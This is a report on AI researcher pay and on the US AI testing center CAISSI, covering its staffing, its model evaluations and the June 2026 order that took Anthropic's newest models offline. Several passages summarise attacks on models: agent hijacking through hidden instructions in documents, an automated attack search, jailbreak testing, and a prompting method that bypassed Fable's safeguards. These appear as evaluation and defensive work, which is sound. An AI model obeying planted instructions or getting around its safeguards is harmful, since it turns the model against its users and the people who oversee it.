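The payroll data end before the bidding of 2025, when Meta tried to build a new AI team by hiring from its rivals. Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, described reports of seven- and eight-figure offers to experienced researchers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale, and that the offers were not simple signing bonuses. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) still calls the packages "alleged".

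*Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) describes a researcher who reportedly joined Meta for a package worth more than $1 billion and left after a year, in September 2026. The amount the researcher received isn't publicly known. Such packages usually consist mostly of stock that vests, or becomes the employee's property, over several years. Someone who leaves early normally loses the stock that hasn't vested.

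Company accounts are more reliable than reports of offers. Kabir calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company spent an average of $106,920 a month per employee in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year. The quarter was not unusual, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half of the year. The average covers all staff, including sales and administration, and is higher than what they take home.

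OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025. Its accounts, as summarized in Eastmoney's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026), show about £87.3 million in wages and £168 million in share awards. That is roughly £794,000 in wages and £1.53 million in shares per person, more than double the previous year's total. The wage figure is more certain because the value of the shares depends on what OpenAI turns out to be worth.

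Anthropic's stock began trading on November 19, 2026, at $111.50 a share, after investors in the initial offering had paid $83. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options and more than 1.1 billion other stock awards. Each option gave its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91, so at the offering price an option was worth about $80 on average. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) values the employees' total holdings at $232 billion at the offering price, or roughly $44 million per employee.

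Few employees are close to that average. At least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more each, while Cameron cites an outside estimate that at most 2,800 of the 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million. Most of the value comes from the rise in the share price after people joined, and Anthropic did not offer anyone $44 million as pay. A researcher hired today gets stock at today's price. People who accepted similar terms at startups that failed got nothing from their stock.

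Employees also can't sell everything at once. Fore reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 earnings. But some had sold stock well before the listing. Wilson (2026) estimates in *AI liquidity* that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June.

### Why a slightly better researcher can earn far more

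Epoch AI estimates that postdocs earn around $50,000 a year, most researchers at frontier developers about $1 million, and a few stars more than $30 million. It argues that large differences in pay can arise even when differences in skill are small, through what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect.

The effect occurs only when one person's work can reach a large market and a larger number of slightly worse people would be a poor substitute for that person. Actors meet both conditions better than truck drivers do. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

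AI research meets the first condition because hundreds of millions of people use the same few models. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Kabir. If one researcher's better judgment raised that by a tenth of a percent, the increase would be about $33 million.

It meets the second because computing power limits how many large experiments a company can run. Epoch AI imagines a company with room for ten, where a star would get useful results from three and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, since they tend to find the same two results. The company will therefore pay a great deal for a star who can find the third, and even more if it believes it is in a race that a small lead could decide.

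The argument weakens if experiments are cheap, because a company could then replace one person's good judgment with many attempts by others. It also weakens if there are many star researchers, because one more would add little. Epoch AI cites a model of AI research by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which the value of each extra researcher of the same quality falls exponentially. The model assumes that researchers look for ideas independently, but those who coordinate may do better.

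High pay can have other causes. A researcher who changes employers may know the results of expensive experiments that the new employer hasn't run, and many stars also manage teams. Companies may also overestimate how much the best people matter. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure a researcher's quality, so nobody can say how much of the gap the superstar effect explains.

If the theory is right that a researcher who earns a thirtieth of a star's pay is nearly as good, a government evaluation team doesn't need stars. But that researcher still earns about a million dollars a year.

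### What governments pay

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models for the British government. Its technical staff earn a civil service base salary plus an allowance for technical skills. AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement for researchers and engineers that closed in September 2026, lists the full salary scale. The institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension.

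| Level | Total salary | Of which base | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | about £21,600 |

At the top level, the allowance makes up almost half of the salary. A 2025 advertisement, reposted by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, listed the same total for Level 3 but a lower base of £35,720. The later increase in the base raised pension contributions but not take-home pay.

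The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It was first called the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised a job there for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200. NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) listed the same job at $121,785 to $197,200.

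The upper figure in each range is that year's cap on most federal salaries, which US law ties to level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior officials. But agencies can add recruitment and retention bonuses, and some senior scientific posts have a higher cap. OPM can also approve higher pay for a position it considers critical, normally up to level I of the schedule, about $253,000 in 2026. Anything above that needs the president's approval. Congress has allowed a few agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, to set their own, higher pay scales.

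A person can also work at CAISI without a federal salary. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements, in which another employer usually pays the researcher.

### One researcher, three kinds of offer

The table compares pay for an American who finished a PhD about eight years ago, has published well and could work in the United States or Britain. It uses an assumed exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound. The company figures are averages for all staff, so a sought-after researcher could expect more. The British government figure assumes a Level 6 post.

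| Employer | Yearly pay | In dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.28 million | $1.28 million | Average staff cost, third quarter of 2026 (Kabir) |
| OpenAI, Britain | £794,000, plus £1.53 million in shares | $1.07 million, plus $2.06 million in shares | Average for 2025 (Eastmoney) |
| US university | $155,000 | $155,000 | Average professor, 2025 (Sternlicht) |
| CAISSI | up to $197,200 | up to $197,200 | Posting of February 2026 (NIST) |
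| AISI | £125,000–£135,000 | $169,000–$182,000 | Advertisement of September 2026 (AI Security Institute) |

OpenAI's British wages alone are about six times the AISI salary. Four years at CAISI's maximum salary would pay $788,800, and Anthropic spends that much on an average employee in just over seven months. A large raise would not close this gap. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, that would employ fewer than eight people.

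Universities hired 145 of the new AI PhDs of 2024 in the Taulbee Survey and governments hired nine, even though both government posts could pay more than the average professor earns. The salary comparison is imperfect, because new graduates would earn less than a mid-career researcher in either sector and professors can often add summer pay and consulting fees. Still, low pay explains why researchers choose companies over public employers much better than it explains why they choose universities over governments.

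### How much pay explains

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in industry, FedScoop reported. He is probably right that pay makes recruiting harder, but its effect is hard to separate from that of computing power, because the companies that pay most also have the most chips. More researchers moved to industry as pay and computing power both grew.

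Some people accept much lower pay to work in government. The AI Security Institute says its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist, a post he has since left. Neither he nor the institute's other recruits have published their old and new salaries, but moving from one of those companies to the institute's pay scale would normally mean a large cut. The institute doesn't say how many such people it employs, or how many candidates turned it down over pay.

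Irving explains on the institute's recruitment page that he found it "extremely motivating" to do technical work alongside policy experts and civil servants, though people quoted on such pages are bound to be positive. Professors who stay at universities give similar reasons. Anasse Bari of New York University told Sternlicht that he had received many offers from industry but put his university work first, and Luís Amaral of Northwestern University objected to how AI companies promote their models.

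Companies can also appeal to a sense of mission. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic has asked candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question suggests that the company worries about attracting people who mainly want money. Asking it provides only weak evidence about what Anthropic's staff want, since candidates can guess the right answer.

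Access to unreleased models gives government teams an advantage mostly over universities. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* offers recruits pre-release access to several companies' models, "ample compute", freedom from product pressure and opportunities to publish. A researcher at OpenAI sees OpenAI's models earlier and more closely, but seldom gets to examine Anthropic's before release. AISI may therefore be the better place to work for someone who wants to compare developers' safeguards.

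Speed of hiring may matter too. AISI usually gives applicants for technical jobs one or two skills tests and two to four interviews. In the United States, CAISI's research scientist post came under a direct-hire authority, which NIST says means officials need not rate and rank applicants or give preference to veterans. Applicants must still take a drug test and keep their résumés to two pages. Neither body publishes how long hiring takes, so it is unclear whether they are slower than companies.

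Job security has traditionally drawn people to government work, but it is weak at CAISI. The post is temporary, though NIST may extend it for up to four years without a new competition. A recruit may also face a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the government certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. A tenured professor who took the post would be giving up a far more secure job.

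A researcher who accepts all of this may still find no government vacancy. None of the six teams listed in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* was hiring at the end of September 2026, and the AI Security Institute had no technical posts open in November. Most of the AI doctoral students in the 2020 survey cited by CSET were interested in government research, so a lack of suitable posts may limit the number of government researchers as much as pay does.

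### Company stock and conflicts of interest

Stock is another obstacle for anyone moving from a frontier developer to the US government. A federal criminal law bars government employees from working on a specific matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. The rules exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded stock when the matter involves particular companies, but most Anthropic employees hold far more than that.

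The simplest solution is to sell the stock. Someone who keeps it can stay out of any work that affects the company, but a tester who isn't allowed to work on Anthropic's models, and perhaps those of its direct competitors, is of limited use to a small team. A waiver is also possible, though it would invite doubts about the results.

Because of the limits on early sales, a person who left Anthropic for CAISI this winter might still hold stock that they couldn't sell, and they would normally lose any stock that hadn't vested. If the government requires an employee to sell stock, it can ease the tax burden by issuing a certificate of divestiture, which postpones capital gains tax as long as the employee puts the money into Treasury securities or diversified funds.

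CAISI's recruits must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after, according to NIST. Britain leaves more to each department's judgment. Its civil servants must declare shareholdings that they could use their position to benefit, and must follow their department's instructions on whether to keep or sell them.

The prospect of a future job is harder to regulate than stock ownership. US officials must step aside from matters involving a company once they start discussing a job with it, but the rule doesn't cover a tester who only hopes for an offer later.

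## The US government's AI testing center, CAISSI

CAISSI is the office within NIST that tests frontier models for the US government. It has had three names since 2023 and three heads in 2026. Companies cooperate with it voluntarily, and it can't block the release of a model.

### From safety to super intelligence

The Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. Under that name, it drafted guidance to help developers find and reduce risks and ran two joint pre-deployment tests with its British counterpart, according to NIST's list of the institute's publications. The Commerce and State departments also launched an international network of similar institutes at a meeting in San Francisco.

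The institute lost favor when President Trump returned to office. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and the institute's staff were not invited to the summit. The following week, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees.

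In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, but Lutnick said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Its testing continued under the new name. CIO Dive reported that technology trade groups welcomed the change, partly because testing stayed voluntary.

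The purpose of the testing changed. The center became industry's main point of contact in government, and its national security work now focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its mission, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes comparing American models with foreign ones, looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added the task of testing whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, which had little to do with safety in the earlier sense.

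The center got its current name in the fall of 2026, after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's general page on AI, had its new title by September 30. The renaming seems to have changed only the vocabulary, since the opening sentence of the center's mission matches the earlier version quoted in Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

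The new Super Intelligence Force may matter more. Trump announced it on October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). It is unclear what authority the Force has over CAISSI. When the Associated Press sent the White House specific questions about the center in November, the White House replied with a general statement about the Force, according to ABC News' copy of the AP story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

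### Staff and budget

No official headcount for CAISSI is public. The best clue is that Britain's AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISSI in the summer of 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

If an average employee costs the government $250,000 a year in salary and benefits, CAISSI's $10 million budget would pay for about 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISSI can have more people only if other employers or other parts of NIST pay some of them. A few dozen employees is therefore a reasonable guess, and not all of them are technical staff.

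The center's staff include some well-known researchers, such as Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Transformer describes the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. ABC News reported that staff have also left, but didn't say how many.

NIST's careers page describes a chemical and biological team and a cyber team. The cyber team tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. A frontier assessment team compares the general abilities of American and foreign models and how they may develop. The Applied Systems team studies how AI performs in real settings, and a partnerships team manages relations with developers.

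The teams build many of their own tests. To study agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document trick an AI agent into working for an attacker, they built a copy of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They also wrote a program that searches for attacks by trying many variants and improving the ones that work best. In slides for an advisory committee, NIST (2026) argued that ordinary security tests often overestimate how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts.

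Published figures for CAISSI's budget differ because some include a loan. ABC News reports the $10 million a year that CAISSI receives from Congress. Transformer reports about $15 million for 2026 because it includes a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The $15 million figure better reflects what CAISSI can spend this year, but because the loan is temporary, the center can count on only the $10 million from Congress in later years.

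Comparisons with Britain's AISI also differ because the sources use different figures for CAISSI's budget. ABC News puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISSI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. With CAISSI budgets of $10 million and $15 million respectively, AISI's budget would be about $80 million or almost $90 million, so the two sources roughly agree about AISI.

### What developers let the center see

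CAISSI's agreements with frontier developers are memoranda of understanding, which usually have no legal force. According to NIST's slides, the agreements give CAISSI privileged access to models before and after release. The developer also waives the terms of service that would normally forbid customers from jailbreaking the model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards). CAISSI shares its results confidentially so that the developer can fix any problems.

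OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the center since the Biden years. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, the Miami Herald reported, and only a handful have led to public reports. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported. Nothing suggests that the agreements ended.

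A technical appendix to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, shows how close this access is. For comparison, CAISSI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Ordinary customers can't turn these safeguards off. But the center reached the models through a cloud connection, and the refusals that the companies had trained into them were still active, so the tests could have missed some dangerous abilities.

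CAISSI leads only unclassified evaluations, so it depends on other agencies for secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. It chairs a group called TRAINS, which includes the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War. The group started under the AI Safety Institute and was still growing in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISSI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI before the government adopts it.

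None of this requires a developer to act on what the center finds. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on several 2026 models list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none that CAISSI discovered. AISI's much larger staff could explain the difference. But CAISSI's results are confidential, so the companies may have fixed problems it reported without crediting it.

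### How the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISSI can test a model with public weights without an agreement, since anyone can download and run it. It tests most Chinese models this way. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on May 1, 2026, describes its work on one of them, from the company DeepSeek.

The testers ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. Mistakes in the setup can make a model look worse than it is, so they first repeated a test DeepSeek had run, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result.

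CAISSI then used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. For longer tasks, the model worked as an agent, taking many steps and using tools within a fixed limit on the amount of text. CAISSI had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well.

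The table shows six of the nine results, with two American models for comparison.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles, not public | 46% | 63% | 79% |
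| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

To combine the results, CAISSI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. The method treats each model as a student with an unknown ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with an unknown difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

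P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models. Because the method estimates each task's difficulty, it can compare models tested on partly different tasks.

On the resulting scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek gives it about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

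CAISSI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested the model matched ones only two months old. The estimates differ because of the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro was close to the leaders on well-known public tests and far behind on the two private ones, which it is less likely to have seen in training. Prior exposure can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public.

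The eight-month figure is less exact than it sounds. Each of the five areas counts equally, so the single test of abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weakest, counts as much as three mathematics tests combined. Outsiders also can't repeat the PortBench result without the questions. Still, CAISSI explained its method in enough detail for others to criticize it. It also reported a result in DeepSeek's favor, finding that its model cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price.

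### Three heads in four months

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, but he was out of the job within four days. Government testing teams rarely recruit someone with his recent experience at two frontier AI developers.

The two accounts of Burns's removal differ. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

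A Commerce Department official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction, and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. According to this account, the department picked someone else while Burns was still filling out new-employee paperwork.

The Commerce account doesn't include a reason for the change of mind, so it doesn't contradict the Post's explanation. The timing makes the Post's version more plausible, since a department doesn't normally replace a director in his first week because it has found a better candidate. But the evidence on both sides comes largely from unnamed people, and Burns's employment at Anthropic was not a secret. If the White House learned of it only after he was hired, it and the department were not communicating much.

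His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official then said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The Commerce Department had not mentioned this in April, when its spokesman announced Fall as the center's "next Director".

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been acting director since then. He has also been director of NIST since June 30, so he divides his time between the two jobs. In July, the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by November 8, when ABC News carried the Associated Press story.

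### The halt to public reports

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that invites AI developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. The order also creates a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of that process, which leaves out CAISSI.

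A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISSI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government carried out the order. They worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISSI was to continue testing internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story.

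There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed report on how testers got around a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same. The case is weaker for overall scores and for Chinese models that anyone can already download and test.

The halt was not complete. CAISSI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 8, and NIST released it on July 17. The 21-page report is in some ways fuller than the DeepSeek report, because it covers security and safeguards as well as ability. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking. But when the testers gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without saying the purpose was malicious, it never refused. The assessment placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 in overall ability, though GPT-5.2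 was about six months older. This six-month gap isn't strictly comparable with DeepSeek's eight months, because CAISSI had dropped the abstract reasoning test.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on July 23. It was much narrower, as the two institutes tested only the cyber abilities and related safeguards of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so this shows that Kimi K3 could break into a small, poorly protected system, but not that it could defeat a well-run one.

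Neither report covers political censorship, which CAISSI examined in its first study of DeepSeek, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). The June halt can't be the only reason, because the DeepSeek V4 Pro report left the subject out a month earlier. The center may have changed its priorities or had too few people to test everything.

The June halt also changed less for American models than the headlines implied. Since the 2025 renaming, the evaluations of individual models that NIST has listed have been of Chinese models, with American ones included mainly for comparison. The center's detailed findings about American models were already confidential under its agreements with the developers, so the public mostly lost the prospect of learning more about them.

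Members of both parties objected. On June 30, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISSI publish its research "to the extent possible". In the letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and businesses, which can use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's new role but wanted the agency and CAISSI to work together. The GLM-5.2 report came out 17 days later, but there is no evidence that the two were connected.

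Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 to ask why the government had removed Burns and Fall, taken down the description of the testing agreements and blocked reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked whether CAISSI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. Khanna treated Fall's departure as a dismissal, but the Commerce Department called it a resignation.

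Khanna asked for answers by September 1. No public reply to either letter is known.

### Closer to the White House

In October, the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier.

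In a November Associated Press story, two former government officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is not clear whether anyone has formally changed jobs. CAISSI is still officially part of the Commerce Department.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan experts to make policy on such powerful technology. There is good evidence of interference with CAISSI's leadership and publications, but none that anyone has altered its results. Cairncross, who helped to stop the reports, is one of the people the three officials would answer to.

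CAISSI was never fully independent, because it is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary is a political appointee. Moving the reporting line would remove one layer between the testers and the president's advisers. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether a missing report reflects a scientific judgment or a political one.

Supporters of the move think it could bring the center influence and money. They have a point about influence, because accurate tests are of little use if they don't reach the people who make decisions. CAISSI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's newest models days before the Commerce Department took them offline in June, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer found that these evaluations had little effect on the decision, which the president's advisers and several business leaders fought over. In Britain,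 AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, so a testing body can be close to power and still do good work.

But there is little evidence so far that these officials will strengthen CAISSI. If Kratsios and Cairncross accepted Lutnick's invitation in the spring, they were already helping to manage the center when it lost its public reports and had little say over Anthropic's models. Kratsios told Congress in July that CAISSI would benefit from more resources, FedScoop reported, but by November its yearly allocation was still $10 million.

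In September, Trump asked the leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Someone with technical knowledge would have to check whether they do it. The center is an obvious choice, but by early November the administration had not said who would do the job.

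## The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's newest models offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The order is the clearest American attempt so far to direct a frontier developer.

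A government can go wrong here because nobody on its staff can test a model properly, or because senior officials decide without asking their experts or before the testers have an answer. These problems are easy to confuse, but hiring more experts helps with the first and not necessarily with the second.

### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that relied on cooperation. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up classified cyberattack tests and design a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models could work with officials to choose the trusted partners who would get early access.

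The framework was not due until August 1, so Anthropic had no finished version to follow when it released Fable 5 on June 9. This weakens administration officials' complaint, reported in Axios' *They screwed us*, that the company failed to "honor" the order.

The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. But officials can still use their powers under other laws, including export control.

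### From release to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already strained. In April, Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to 12 companies, and later to about 40 more, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before hackers found them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), drawing partly on The Washington Post, report in *The week that changed AI* that the administration then approved a list of 111 more organizations. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

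Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners. In the weeks before the launch, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The statement doesn't give the government's share of those hours.

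CAISSI, then still called CAISI, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, Transformer reported. The model was on sale for only three days, so the test could have taken place shortly before the launch or just after it. Anthropic told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. No law required approval, so the two versions may describe the same conversations.

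Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, raised the alarm after its researchers found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards. GeekWire noted that The Wall Street Journal had named Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as the person who told officials. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy mentioned the problem on June 11 during a White House call about something else, and officials urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day and said he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' models. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

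On the morning of June 12, Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide what to do. Officials asked the NSA to review the finding, and it replied that users could remove Fable's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026). Several officials then spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information.

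Accounts of these calls conflict. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic "for hours" to cooperate. A person close to the company said officials gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. Both accounts could be partly right. An Anthropic source put the ultimatum at 1 p.m., and the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., which left time for both a 90-minute deadline and hours of talks.

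Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). His letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export, so the restriction covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

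### How serious was the bypass?

Nobody disputes that Amazon's method worked. The disagreement is about what it would give an attacker.

WIRED reported that the government believed the bypass let ordinary users reach Mythos's hacking abilities. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a similar flaw in a weaker model's safeguards matters less because the model can do less harm.

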